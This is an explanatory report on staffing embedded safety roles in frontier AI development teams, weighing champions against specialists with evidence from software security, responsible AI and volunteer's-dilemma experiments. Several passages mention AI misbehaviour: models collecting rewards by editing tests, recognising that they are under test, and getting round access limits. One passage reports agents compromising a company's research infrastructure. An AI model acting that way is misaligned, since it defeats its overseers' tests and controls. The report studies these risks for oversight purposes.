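# Staffing embedded safety roles in frontier AI development teams

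## What an embedded safety role is

An embedded safety role makes someone inside an AI development team responsible for safety there. The role may take a few hours a week or be a full-time job. It normally exists alongside a central safety team, which is separate from the teams that build models. Having both is useful because many decisions that affect safety come up during ordinary development, long before the central team sees a finished model. For example, an engineer might change what a training run rewards, or a team might swap one version of a model for another a week before release. A person with an embedded role can question such a decision the day it is made.

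Companies have used similar roles in software security for more than a decade. They later introduced them in privacy and in responsible AI, the field concerned with bias, misuse and other harms from AI products. These roles are newer in teams that train the most capable models, and researchers have hardly studied them there.

### The teams in a frontier AI company

A frontier AI company develops general-purpose models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Its pretraining team trains a new model to predict very large amounts of text and other data. The post-training team then trains the model further, using worked examples and rewards for good answers, until it follows instructions, uses tools and refuses some requests. Product teams build the model into chat assistants, coding agents and services for other businesses, while internal tools teams build software for the company's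 own staff. The central safety team studies risks, designs tests and advises the other teams. Executives decide whether to release a model, usually under a frontier safety framework, which is a published policy specifying the tests and safeguards required for particular capabilities.

In practice, safety work crosses these boundaries, and companies redraw them, as OpenAI and Google both did in 2026. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the change at Google DeepMind as seen by its AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on extreme risks from AI. In 2024 that team did much of the company's frontier safety work itself. By July 2026 the work involved very many teams across Google, and the safety researchers were working closely with the teams behind Gemini, the company's main model, to get their methods into production. One method uses probes, small classifiers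 that read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Adding them to a live product was hard because they touch many parts of the infrastructure. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with Shah, reports that the team's bottleneck has moved from working out the ideal approach to getting obviously useful measures adopted "inside a complicated organisation". People who already work in the receiving team are well placed to help with that.

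### Champions and embedded specialists

A safety champion is a developer who takes on safety duties alongside ordinary development work. Suppose a post-training team wants its model to write better code, and an engineer proposes rewarding the model for every program that passes its tests. The team's champion asks whether the model could collect the reward by editing the tests instead of fixing the program. The champion then asks for a short trial run, and for someone to read a sample of the results, before the change goes into the main run. The champion doesn't need deep safety expertise to do this, but does need to hear about the proposal before the team has decided on it.

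An embedded specialist is a full-time safety expert whom the company places in a development team. A typical task involves dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. These tests take time, so a company may start them on an early version of the model while post-training continues. The specialist compares the tested version with the one due for release. If the release version has had, say, two more rounds of training, the specialist asks the testers to run the tests again. This requires a good understanding of the tests and daily access to the team's records.

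Software companies make the same distinction. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022), a study of how security staff and developers work together on fast-release software, lists two separate practices: putting members of the security team into development teams, and appointing a champion, a developer who pays special attention to security. The champion already knows the team's work but has to learn security, whereas the security specialist has to learn the team's work.

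Some jobs at frontier companies fall between central and embedded safety roles. Google DeepMind's advertisement for a *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* describes a full-time expert who develops training methods to make Gemini models safe. The role is in the Gemini Safety group and involves working closely with both the AGI Safety team and the post-training organisation. The job title doesn't show whether the role is embedded, which depends on where the person spends the day and whose meetings they attend.

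### Where the champion idea came from

Software companies turned to champions because they had too few security staff to put one in every team. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes a forerunner of this role in the process that Microsoft adopted after a series of company-wide "security pushes" in 2002. At the start of a project, the product team asked the central security team for an adviser, known internally as a "security buddy". The buddy reviewed plans, told the product team's managers whether the security work was on track, and stayed with the project until release. The central team carried out a Final Security Review so that someone outside the product team judged whether the software was ready.

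The buddy belonged to the central team, not the product team. Microsoft deliberately kept the central team small relative to its engineering workforce, and advisers were supposed to help product teams solve their own problems. Lipner and Howard wrote that for the process to grow with the company, security skills had to be spread across all product teams, which is close to the argument for champions.

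Other firms were moving the same way. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is a recurring survey of companies' software security practices. Its second edition, published by InformIT, covered thirty firms as of September 2009. All thirty considered an internal software security group essential to success. Half of these groups had 13 people or fewer, and the survey also found a "satellite" of developers, architects and others around them. *Exploring the Shift*, an article on software security programmes, describes satellite members as people in the development organisation who are interested in better security and often act as security champions.

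Security Boulevard's *BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019) reports that the average firm had one security group member for every 73 developers. With teams of ten, each specialist would have covered about seven teams. The average security group had 13 people and the average satellite had 110. Among the top-scoring firms, 86 per cent had a satellite, though a firm that takes security seriously would probably score well and recruit a satellite anyway. By 2021, according to TechBeacon's *BSIMM12 is here*, the survey covered 128 firms with more than 3,000 security group members and 6,000 people in satellites, "also known as 'security champions.'"

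Asthana, Ifland and colleagues, writing in 2019 for the software industry group SAFECode, say that central security teams have too few staff to support every development team. Central staff also often do not know how a particular team works, and developers tend to see them as "bad cops". In the same series, Beckers, Martin and Ozmore relay a product manager's complaint that security people fly in like helicopter parents, object to everything and leave the team to sort it out. Their remedy is an active developer inside the team who finds problems early, translates between developers and security staff, and may take a problem to the security team or to management.

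Privacy specialists borrowed the idea of security champions. For *Privacy Champions in Software Teams*, Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021) interviewed 12 people who promoted users' privacy in their software teams, modelling the study partly on earlier research into security champions. The researchers suspected that such people were hard to find because the role is usually informal and poorly defined. The interviewees thought that raising privacy in design reviews did more for the final product than company-wide awareness training. This favours having someone inside the team, but it is the opinion of people who already did the job.

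Responsible AI followed a similar pattern. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), an interview study of people whose work shaped machine-learning products, noted that companies were assigning responsible AI work to individuals both formally and informally. Microsoft later made "responsible AI champion" an official title.

### How the holder is chosen, how much time the role gets, and whom the holder reports to

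People who discuss champions often treat three separate choices as one. The company has to decide whether the holder will be a volunteer, who may give up the role, or a member whom a manager assigns to it as part of the job. It also has to decide how many hours the role gets. The third choice is the reporting line, which is the chain of managers who set the holder's work, appraise it, and decide pay and promotion.

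People usually picture a champion as a part-time volunteer who reports to the development manager, and an embedded specialist as a full-time appointee who reports to the central safety team. A company can also combine these choices in other ways, as the invented examples below show.

| | Reports to the development team's manager | Reports to the central safety team |
|---|---|---|
| **Volunteer, part-time** | A post-training engineer offers to check reward changes four hours a week | The same engineer offers, and a central safety manager directs and appraises those four hours |
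| **Volunteer, full-time** | A pretraining researcher asks to swap model work for safety work in the same team | A central safety researcher asks for a posting inside the pretraining team |
| **Assigned, part-time** | A manager gives a product engineer one day a week to check test records | A manager names the engineer, and the central safety team directs and appraises that day |
| **Assigned, full-time** | A manager moves a safety expert on the team into the role | The central safety team posts one of its experts to the team |

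Published software security guidance uses the word "champion" for different kinds of role. UKHSA's *Security champions*, the UK Health Security Agency's guidance for its software teams, requires every delivery team to nominate at least one champion, who should have a strong interest in the subject. OWASP SAMM, a widely used model for improving software security, gives the champion a set number of hours a week and allows a developer, tester or product manager to hold the role. Beckers and colleagues want the role to be full-time or nearly so, and warn against giving it to someone who already has several other roles.

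Volunteering and assignment are also hard to separate in practice. Asthana and colleagues describe senior developers whom managers have "voluntold" to help because of an audit finding or a client's request. A developer who could not have refused is an assigned member, whatever the company calls the arrangement. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of responsible AI, uses "champion" both for self-motivated advocates and for people with a formal, trained role. That works for comparing champions with everyone else, which is the study's purpose, but not for comparing volunteers with assigned members. Such a comparison is also hard to interpret if the volunteers had more time, or a more sympathetic manager, than the assigned members.

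### How frontier AI differs from software security

Security champions work with fairly settled knowledge. The 2019 BSIMM survey measured 119 security activities. Beckers and colleagues expect a champion to know the public lists of vulnerabilities and their ratings. When a scanner finds a listed flaw, the champion and the team rarely dispute that it is a flaw, though they may argue about when to fix it.

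Frontier AI has much less of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had published policies, some of which differed substantially. It quotes Microsoft's policy on the "nascent and evolving understanding" of how to assess and manage frontier risks. Tests of whether a model has the aims its developers intended are in an even worse state. Shah and Farquhar write that a project in this area is usually either important or tractable, but not both. A safety champion in a post-training team will therefore often have to argue from judgment where a security champion could point to a rule, and a manager in a hurry will probably find a judgment easier to overrule.

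The harms differ too. Ordinary software fails often enough for a company to count the failures. Lipner and Howard compared the security bulletins Microsoft issued in the year after Windows 2000 came out with those for Windows Server 2003, the first version built with most of the new process. They also reported that the newer system's web server had needed one bulletin in two years, but they thought it too early for firm conclusions. The worst harms from an AI model may be very rare, so several years without a disaster would be weak evidence that a company's embedded roles were working. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, reserves its highest capability level for new routes to severe harm with "no ready precedent", and at that level it requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. Someone in an embedded role may therefore have to monitor training runs as well as launches.

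Ordinary software teams also face pressure to release. Asthana and colleagues open with a team that has to ship the next day, cannot finish its risk assessment and asks for an exception. They also describe a head of product security who grants such requests all the time. In *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps*, Rajapakse, Zahedi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 54 studies of security in fast-release software and concluded that balancing speed against security remains a significant problem. Frontier companies also face strong competition and have many releases to review. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, Microsoft reported nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, or about ten every working day.

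Giving in to deadline pressure is more dangerous in frontier AI because some mistakes can't be undone. A team that ships a flawed web application can usually patch it, but a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back. Findings from software security about how deadlines put pressure on security champions should therefore apply to AI teams at least as strongly, but the field's methods for measuring success carry over much less well.

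### How much direct evidence exists

No one appears to have published a study of safety champions inside a frontier AI developer, although a brief search could have missed one. The closest thing is an account from Microsoft, which trains its own models. Microsoft reports that its responsible AI champions work across its product groups and support the day-to-day use of its internal standard. Division-level leaders are above the champions, and a council under the company's president and its chief technology officer is above those leaders. Microsoft is describing its own programme, and it does not compare teams with champions to teams without them.

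Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article about the company's IT department, describes how champions there review impact assessments and act as the contact point for teams that build AI tools. The department looked for them among "early adopters and enthusiasts". It has more than 80 AI projects, including an assistant that reports burnt-out lights and another that answers questions about the day's restaurant menus. Champions who review such tools deal with far smaller risks, and probably looser deadlines, than someone on a team training a frontier model.

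Independent research covers related work, such as AI ethics in technology companies. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on 25 interviews with ethics workers in these companies. Colleagues mostly welcomed the workers' goals, but the workers met friction from several directions when they tried to put those goals into practice. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on interviews across eight technology companies, found that because AI ethics teams were new and small, volunteers and contractors shaped the work as much as full-time staff did. That study and the 2020 interviews on responsible AI both left out people who only do research, so they are probably of little use for understanding pretraining teams.

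Nahar and colleagues came closest to watching the daily work. In 2023 they spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation, where a central governance team had written templates, workflows and training for responsible AI. Data scientists largely ignored this guidance. One skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation, and one team filled in its forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied. The researchers did not test whether a champion in each project team would have changed this.

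## The tasks, the hours and the number of people needed

### Duties through one model's development

The number of people a company needs depends first on what it asks them to do. Software security defines the tasks of its "security champions" fairly clearly. Black Duck's industry survey *BSIMM14* (2023) describes champions who run security tools, sort the results, research difficult problems and make sure the team passes its security checkpoints. OWASP SAMM also calls for them to take part in every risk assessment, threat assessment and architecture review.

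Much of this work is noticing a problem and taking it to the right person, which should carry over to AI development. The technical judgments carry over less well, because AI has fewer settled rules. The table lists the security duties, adapted to the development of one model, and separates those that can be done in a few hours a week from those that need a full-time expert.

| Stage | What a part-time champion can do | What needs an embedded specialist |
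|---|---|---|
| **Planning** | Ask what new abilities the team expects, and get safety tests into the schedule | Work out which dangerous capabilities the model might gain and how to test for them |
| **Data and reward design** | Record where new data came from; ask how the model could collect a reward without doing the task | Design trials that show whether a reward teaches deception or other unwanted behaviour |
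| **Training** | Check that someone is watching the run and knows whom to call | Interpret odd behaviour during the run and judge whether it justifies a pause |
| **Evaluation** | Record which version of the model the testers received, and keep the full results | Choose the tests; judge whether the model showed its full ability or recognised that it was under test |
| **Internal use** | List the staff and AI agents that use the model, and the systems they can reach | Test whether the model can get round the limits on its access |
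| **Release** | Check that the required tests are finished, and report late changes to the model | Decide whether a late change means repeating tests, and whether the safeguards are strong enough |
| **Incidents** | Save the logs, alert the central safety team and follow up repairs | Find the cause and identify other models or runs that share it |

A company that has only champions still needs somebody, usually the central safety team, to do the work in the right-hand column. Part-time staff are least suited to the training stage, because a large run continues day and night and a warning on Tuesday evening can't wait until the champion's safety hours on Thursday.

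Responding to incidents takes both kinds of holder. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI shut down a computing service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training through rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August, it placed further restrictions on one model, Astra, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59 per cent, but growth in work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

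Decisions like these need specialists and senior managers. But each team then had to rearrange its own work, and a champion would be well placed to notice if a risky experiment had moved to a model the new restrictions did not cover.

Timing matters too. Beckers and colleagues describe a development team that scanned its software only once, at the end of the production cycle, and delivered it after it passed. After a security champion joined, the team realised that the single scan was missing high-risk defects, and within a few months it was finding and fixing them itself. This is one anecdote from advocates of the role, but an AI team that waits until just before release to test for dangerous capabilities could make a similar mistake. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which gives embedded staff more to do in the early stages.

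### What published guidance asks for

OWASP SAMM does not specify how many hours a week a champion should spend on the role. Companies that use it grade themselves on whether none, some, at least half, or most of their teams have a champion. They also check whether champions get suitable training, brief their teams regularly, and review the results of outside tests before these are added to the team's backlog.

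UKHSA requires each team to have at least one champion and to give champions time and training, but it does not specify how much time. It recommends, but does not require, that champions take part in threat modelling, architecture reviews and incident response. To measure success, it rates a team green only if its champion is trained and actively engaged, amber if the champion is inactive, and red if the team has no champion. An AI company could use the same scale to keep inactive champions out of its coverage figures.

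Other advice does include hours, and it varies widely. In *Conclusion* (2024), the last article in a series on champions, the security firm Semgrep tells companies to expect at most one to four hours a week. Beckers and colleagues want a nearly full-time role, probably because their champion has a different job, which may include responsibility for design reviews, code reviews and checks on testing. All of these figures are practitioners' judgments, and none comes from a trial comparing different amounts of time.

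Forrester's *Four Things You Should Know About Security Champions Networks (But Probably Don’t)* (2026) warns that vague, growing duties overload champions, who then lose interest. The research firm advises starting with a narrow scope, agreeing the hours and reviewing the workload once or twice a year. For an AI team, that means picking duties from the table before setting the hours. A champion with two hours a week could ask questions at the planning and reward-design meetings but not also review the team's daily changes.

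### The claim that firms with champions score 25 per cent higher

Advocates of security champions often cite BSIMM14, in which firms with champions scored 25 per cent higher on average than firms without them. Assessors interviewed staff at 130 firms, 80 of which had champions, and counted how many of 126 security activities each firm carried out. The scorecard implies an average of about 46 activities across all firms, so firms with champions averaged roughly 50 and those without averaged roughly 40.

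A small part of this gap comes from the scoring. Three of the 126 activities are creating or expanding the group of champions, training it, and spotting new members, and a firm without champions can hardly earn credit for these. Assessors credited 71 firms with the first activity, 44 with the second and eight with the third. Even if all of those firms were among the 80 with champions, the three activities would raise that group's average by only about 1.5, out of a gap of about ten.

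The age of a firm's security programme probably affects its score more than having champions does. Older programmes score higher and are also more likely to have champions. Black Duck had assessed 49 of the firms at least twice, with an average of 33.5 months between the first two assessments. Their scores rose by an average of 13.1 activities, which is more than the gap between firms with and without champions. Over the same period, the number credited with creating a champions group rose from 13 to 37. Champions may have contributed to the higher scores, but the firms were also expanding much of their other security work at the time.

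Black Duck says of the link between champions and scores that "we don't have enough data to say which is the cause". Some of its figures also conflict. On one page, more than 80 per cent of firms in the top-scoring group have champions, compared with 20 per cent in the bottom group, but on the next page the figures are 88 and 38 per cent.

The score also counts what a firm does and does not directly measure how many flaws or break-ins it has. ITPro's *Agile development has a security problem* reports that "teams" with champions score 25 per cent higher, but the survey scored whole firms. An AI company deciding whether to put a champion in each post-training team would need a comparison between teams, which BSIMM14 does not offer.

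### How much of a team's work one champion can see

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company has 20 teams of ten developers, and each team has one champion who spends 20 per cent of a 40-hour week on safety. That is eight hours a week per champion and 160 across the company, equal to four full-time staff.

Now suppose each team makes 50 changes a week, to code, data or training settings, and each needs 15 minutes of safety review. Coverage, in this case the share of changes that the champion reviews, is the time available divided by the time needed:

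coverage = champion's hours ÷ (number of changes × hours per review)

Reviewing all 50 changes takes 12.5 hours, so a champion with eight hours can review 32 of them, or 64 per cent. The other 18 go ahead without safety review. Reviewing every change across the company would take the equivalent of 6.25 full-time staff.

Four embedded specialists, each looking after five teams, would provide the same 160 hours and reach the same 64 per cent. They would bring more expertise than champions, but each would have to follow the work of 50 developers. A champion follows only one team, but if that person is ill for a week, the team has no coverage during that time.

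Real companies often have fewer champions than this. The firms in BSIMM14 had about 7,500 champions and 3,600 central security specialists for some 270,000 developers, or one champion for every 36 developers and one specialist for every 75. At those ratios, the invented company would have five or six champions and two or three specialists. Even if a company aims for one champion per team, some teams may have no volunteer.

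The calculation also assumes the best case, in which the champion spends all eight hours reviewing changes. If training and briefings take two of those hours, coverage falls to 48 per cent. It falls further if delivery work takes up some of the safety hours.

### What AI agents do to the workload

AI agents, which can write code, run experiments and check results with little supervision, have greatly increased how much work a development team can produce. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that the company was shipping several times as much code per active contributor as it did before 2025.

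The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, between March and October, agents working alone raised their success rate from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the rate was 29 per cent for building the environments in which models train and take tests. Mistakes in these environments matter for safety because they can teach a model the wrong behaviour or make a test misleading.

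These figures can't be converted directly into a number of changes to review, because agents also answer questions and watch runs. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) provides a better basis for the calculation. It reports that code output per engineer grew by 200 per cent in a year, which means it tripled. The results below assume that the number of changes in the invented team also triples and that reviews still take 15 minutes.

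| Champion's review time per week | Coverage of 50 changes | Coverage of 150 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 64% | 21% |
| 6 hours | 48% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 32% | 11% |

The review work now takes 37.5 hours a week in each team, almost a full-time job. Covering all 20 teams fully would take nearly 19 full-time staff instead of four. Some companies are adding safety staff, but perhaps not that quickly. OpenAI recorded a 77 per cent rise in the weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment between January and September 2026. The same increase in a champion's eight hours a week would raise coverage only from 21 to 38 per cent.

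Agents can also make it harder for a champion to hear about changes. OpenAI reports that researchers post fewer requests for technical help in one of its main internal channels, and that one team has stopped holding office hours. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes an Anthropic employee who went to fix a problem and found that a colleague's agent had already fixed it. The colleague had scheduled the agent to look for feedback that nobody had answered within 24 hours. A champion who relies on meetings and conversation would miss a change like that, so champions need access to an automatic record of changes, including those that agents start.

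### Reviewing by risk and with AI reviewers

One response is to review only the risky changes. In BSIMM14, 63 of the 130 firms ranked their applications by risk. An AI team would also have to rank individual changes, because a single project can contain both low-risk changes, such as a new button, and high-risk ones, such as a new reward. If 30 of the 150 weekly changes affect rewards, training data, safeguards or what agents may access, reviewing them takes 7.5 hours, which just fits into the time the champion has each week. The champion still reviews only 20 per cent of all changes, but that includes every change ranked as risky.

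This works only if the ranking is right, and size is a poor guide to risk. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken the system for checking users' identities. The engineer said they would not have caught it alone. A champion should also check some of the changes ranked as low-risk. If six of those 120 changes are actually high-risk, a weekly random sample of ten has about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one, rising to 88 per cent over four weeks. But the ten reviews take 2.5 hours, which leaves time for only 22 of the 30 changes ranked as high-risk.

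An AI reviewer could close that gap. Anthropic built one in which several agents look for bugs in a proposed change, check one another's findings and rank them by severity. The company runs it on nearly every code change, and the share that receive substantive comments has risen from 16 to 54 per cent. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, so reviewing all 150 changes would cost a team roughly $2,250 to $3,750 a week. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

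If the AI's findings cut the champion's reading time per change from 15 minutes to ten, the 30 high-risk changes would take five hours. Adding the 2.5-hour sample makes 7.5 hours, which brings the plan back within eight hours. Spreading eight hours over all 150 changes would leave about three minutes for each, barely enough to skim it.

Anthropic's results come from ordinary code review, and the company sells the tool. Its engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of the findings as incorrect, which suggests that false alarms are rare but does not show how many problems the tool missed. A company can measure that by planting known faults and counting how many the tool catches. The planted faults should include some that matter for safety, such as a reward that a model can collect by hiding its mistakes. The code for such a reward may run without errors, so a search for bugs could miss it. If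 the same model writes and reviews the code, it may make the same mistake twice.

Anthropic leaves the final approval of each change to a person. The champion also has to decide which kinds of change count as high-risk, and to challenge bad ideas before a person or an agent starts work on them. A half-hour conversation about a flawed reward may prevent dozens of changes built on it. The champion needs some of the hours that AI reviewers free up for these conversations.

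## When volunteers hold the role

Even if AI reviewers save champions some time, a company still has to find someone on each team to take the role. Asking for volunteers is easy and tends to attract people who already care about safety. But it gives the company little control over which teams get a champion, and volunteers often take on burdens that their employer doesn't notice until they leave.

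### The case for volunteers

Volunteers usually want to do the work. Ten of the 12 privacy champions whom Tahaei and colleagues interviewed gave personal reasons for promoting privacy, such as empathy with users or a belief in privacy as a human right. One began promoting privacy after Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance. Only one mentioned tangible rewards as a motive. This interest suits a role that depends on noticing things, because someone who cares how a model earns its rewards will probably read a proposal closely without prompting. But the researchers looked for people already known as active advocates, so the interviews can't show how many volunteers lose interest.

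Colleagues may also take a volunteer more seriously because the volunteer chose to take on the burden. Rivas and Sutter (2008) tested a simple version of this idea in *The dos and don’ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*. They put students in groups of four and gave each student 25 units a round to keep or contribute to a shared pot that benefited everyone. In some groups, any member could lead by contributing first, in view of the others. In other groups, the experimenters chose who went first, copying the sequence of leaders from the volunteer groups. Over the first 16 rounds, contributions averaged 15.7 units with volunteer leaders, 8.7 with imposed leaders and 10.0 with no leader, so imposing a leader did not raise contributions.

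Other experiments had different results. *Voluntary Leadership* (Arbak and Villeval, 2013) found that volunteer leaders were not necessarily more influential than leaders chosen at random. *How to Select the Leader in a One-Shot Public Goods Game* (2025) compared four ways of choosing leaders and found that letting every volunteer lead worked worst. When several people led, each could leave the effort to the others, and when nobody volunteered, the whole group took it as a bad sign. Groups did better when the experimenters picked one person at random and let that person refuse.

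The participants in that experiment had new partners every round, whereas Rivas and Sutter kept each group together for 24 rounds, which is more like a working team. Even so, paying into a pot is very different from persuading colleagues to delay a training run. For an AI team, the results offer some support for asking one engineer, who is free to say no, instead of appealing to the whole team.

Volunteers may also find it easier to disagree with management. A volunteer who resigns from the role in protest keeps their ordinary development job, and the resignation can alert others to the problem. But the manager they oppose usually appraises their development work too, and can hold back a promotion without mentioning safety. The option to leave the role is therefore a much weaker protection than the freedom to oppose the manager.

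### What Forrester's 83 per cent figure can show

Forrester reports that 83 per cent of effective security champion programmes rely on self-motivated volunteers. This doesn't show that volunteering made the programmes effective. To find out, a company would also need to know how many unsuccessful programmes relied on volunteers.

Forrester's figure is consistent with volunteer programmes succeeding far more often than others, or at almost the same rate. Suppose 60 of 100 programmes are effective, and volunteers staff 50 of those 60, or 83 per cent. If volunteers also staff 33 of the 40 ineffective programmes, 60 per cent of volunteer programmes succeed, compared with 59 per cent of the rest. If they staff only 20 of the ineffective ones, the success rates are 71 and 33 per cent.

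The cause could also run the other way, since a successful programme can attract volunteers more easily. It is unclear how companies know that their programmes are effective. Forrester found that only 7 per cent of organisations use dedicated tools to measure whether a programme reduces risk or changes behaviour, and that many report attendance and engagement because those are easier to count. An AI company could have a popular volunteer network and still not know whether the network had prevented any unsafe changes.

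### Why some teams have no volunteer

A team may have no champion even if every member wants one, because each may hope that someone else will volunteer. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes this situation as a game in which each of N people decides whether to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone receives a benefit, b, but each volunteer loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets nothing.

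In an AI team, the benefit b to each member might come from catching safety problems before they delay a release. Volunteering might mean losing evenings and waiting longer for a promotion. Each member would volunteer if nobody else were going to, but would rather a colleague did it.

If the members are all alike and can't coordinate, the solution is for each to volunteer with the same probability, p. At this probability, volunteering and waiting must be equally attractive, or everyone would switch to the better option. Volunteering gives a certain payoff of b − c. Waiting gives b unless all the other N − 1 people wait too, so the two are equal when:

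b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

Rearranging this gives the chance that each person volunteers:

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

Nobody volunteers if all N people wait, which has a probability of (1 − p)^N, or:

chance of no volunteer = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The table shows the results for three team sizes. A c/b of 0.25 means that the burden of the role on a volunteer is a quarter of the benefit each member gets from having a champion.

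| Team size | Chance that each person volunteers, c/b = 0.25 | Chance of no volunteer, c/b = 0.1 | Chance of no volunteer, c/b = 0.25 | Chance of no volunteer, c/b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1% | 6% | 25% |
| 5 | 29% | 6% | 18% | 42% |
| 10 | 14% | 8% | 21% | 46% |

In a company with 20 teams of ten people, a c/b of 0.25 would leave about four teams without a champion, even though about 29 people would volunteer on average. Nearly nine teams would have two or more volunteers, and about seven would have exactly one. The company could ask some of the extra volunteers to help another team, although they would know less about its work.

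The cost of volunteering affects the chance of getting a volunteer more than team size does. At a c/b of 0.25, doubling a team from five people to ten raises the chance of no volunteer by only about four percentage points. Doubling the cost for a ten-person team raises that chance from 21 to 46 per cent, which would leave about nine of the 20 teams uncovered. A company that wants more volunteers should therefore start by reducing this cost, for example by protecting volunteers' hours and counting the work towards promotion.

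### How well the model fits real groups

The model assumes that everyone has the same costs and benefits, knows this, and cares only about their own payoff. It also assumes that people decide at the same moment without talking to each other, and that one volunteer is enough. Real colleagues talk and often know who is interested, so they should leave the role unfilled less often than the model predicts.

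But colleagues also differ in how much they value safety. In a team where everyone thinks the risks are exaggerated, the burden of the role may outweigh the benefit for every member, and then nobody will volunteer. The teams without a champion may therefore be the ones that most need one, whereas in the model, gaps occur at random.

Experiments have mostly found more volunteers than the model predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had participants play once, offering each member of a group 10 euros if at least one of them volunteered. Volunteering cost 5 or 8 euros. At the lower cost, 67 per cent of groups of three had a volunteer, close to the predicted 65 per cent. At the higher cost, 41 per cent did, compared with a predicted 28 per cent. All 16 larger groups, which had between 15 and about 100 members, had a volunteer. For groups of 15, the model predicts a 48 per cent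 chance of no volunteer at the lower cost and a 79 per cent chance at the higher one.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, also tested a range of group sizes. As the model predicts, each person was less likely to volunteer in a larger group. But larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, which is the opposite of the prediction.

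A field experiment came closer to ordinary work. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (2025), Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter hired more than 2,000 people through a German online job platform to rate comments for hate speech. After the first batch, they told the workers that their team needed one volunteer to rate another 30 comments, and that everyone in the team would receive a 90-cent bonus if anyone volunteered. Between 51 and 55 per cent volunteered, whether the team had three, 30 or 300 members.

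The workers did respond to incentives, with 68 per cent volunteering when the bonus depended only on their own decision and 27 per cent when there was no bonus. Team size began to matter when the researchers made clear that the extra ratings had no purpose beyond the payment, which is encouraging for safety work because its purpose is obvious. Workers were also more likely to volunteer if they expected someone else to, although in the model that is a reason to hold back. This suggests that making existing volunteers visible could attract more.

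The experiments probably make volunteering look easier than it is in an AI company. Rating a batch of comments took about 15 minutes on average, and the workers were anonymous. A champion gives up hours every week for months and has to question the work of colleagues who may later review the champion's own work. The example of four uncovered teams in 20 is best read as an illustration of how gaps arise, because nobody has measured the burden and benefit of the role in a frontier AI team.

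### Who takes on work that doesn't help promotion

In mixed groups, women may volunteer more often than men for work that does little for their careers. *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (Babcock, Recalde and colleagues, 2017) opens with data from a large public university whose faculty senate emailed 3,271 academics to ask for committee members. Seven per cent of the women volunteered, compared with 2.6 per cent of the men. Women made up about a quarter of the faculty but more than a third of the committee members.

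To find out why, the researchers ran an experiment with 150 students, 82 men and 68 women. The students played ten rounds in anonymous groups of three, and the groups changed every round. Each group had two minutes for one member to click a button. If nobody clicked, all three earned $1. If someone did, that person earned $1.25 and the other two $2 each. Someone volunteered in 84 per cent of rounds, whereas a version of Diekmann's model for these rules predicts 54 per cent. Over the ten rounds, women volunteered 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times. Differences in altruism, agreeableness and attitudes to risk did not explain the gap.

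The researchers then repeated the experiment with 117 students, with only men or only women in the room. The gap disappeared, with women volunteering 2.71 times on average and men 2.67. Groups of men found a volunteer about as often as groups of women. The gap in mixed groups more likely arises because both sexes expect women to volunteer, so men wait and women step in. If women simply liked helping more, all-female groups should have found a volunteer more often than all-male groups.

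In a third experiment, with 80 students, an extra participant looked at photographs of the three group members and asked one of them to volunteer. In mixed groups, a woman received the request 39 per cent of the time and a man 27 per cent. Male and female requesters both favoured women. Of the people asked, 66 per cent volunteered, compared with 14 per cent of the others.

The participants were students playing for about a dollar a round, with no career at stake. The result also applies only to work that does not help with promotion, and a safety role may help with promotion at some AI companies. But a team leader who needs a champion has good reason to ask the person most likely to agree, and that could reproduce the pattern. A company can check for this by recording whom its managers ask, who accepts, and how quickly those people are promoted compared with their colleagues.

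### Pressures on volunteers

Two interview studies describe this kind of work in the most detail, but neither covers only volunteers. Eight of the 12 people in Tahaei and colleagues' study had an official privacy or security title or role. Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* held or had held paid ethics jobs. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had little formal authority and had to persuade people to support each change. Volunteers have even less standing, so they probably face most of the interviewees' problems to at least the same degree.

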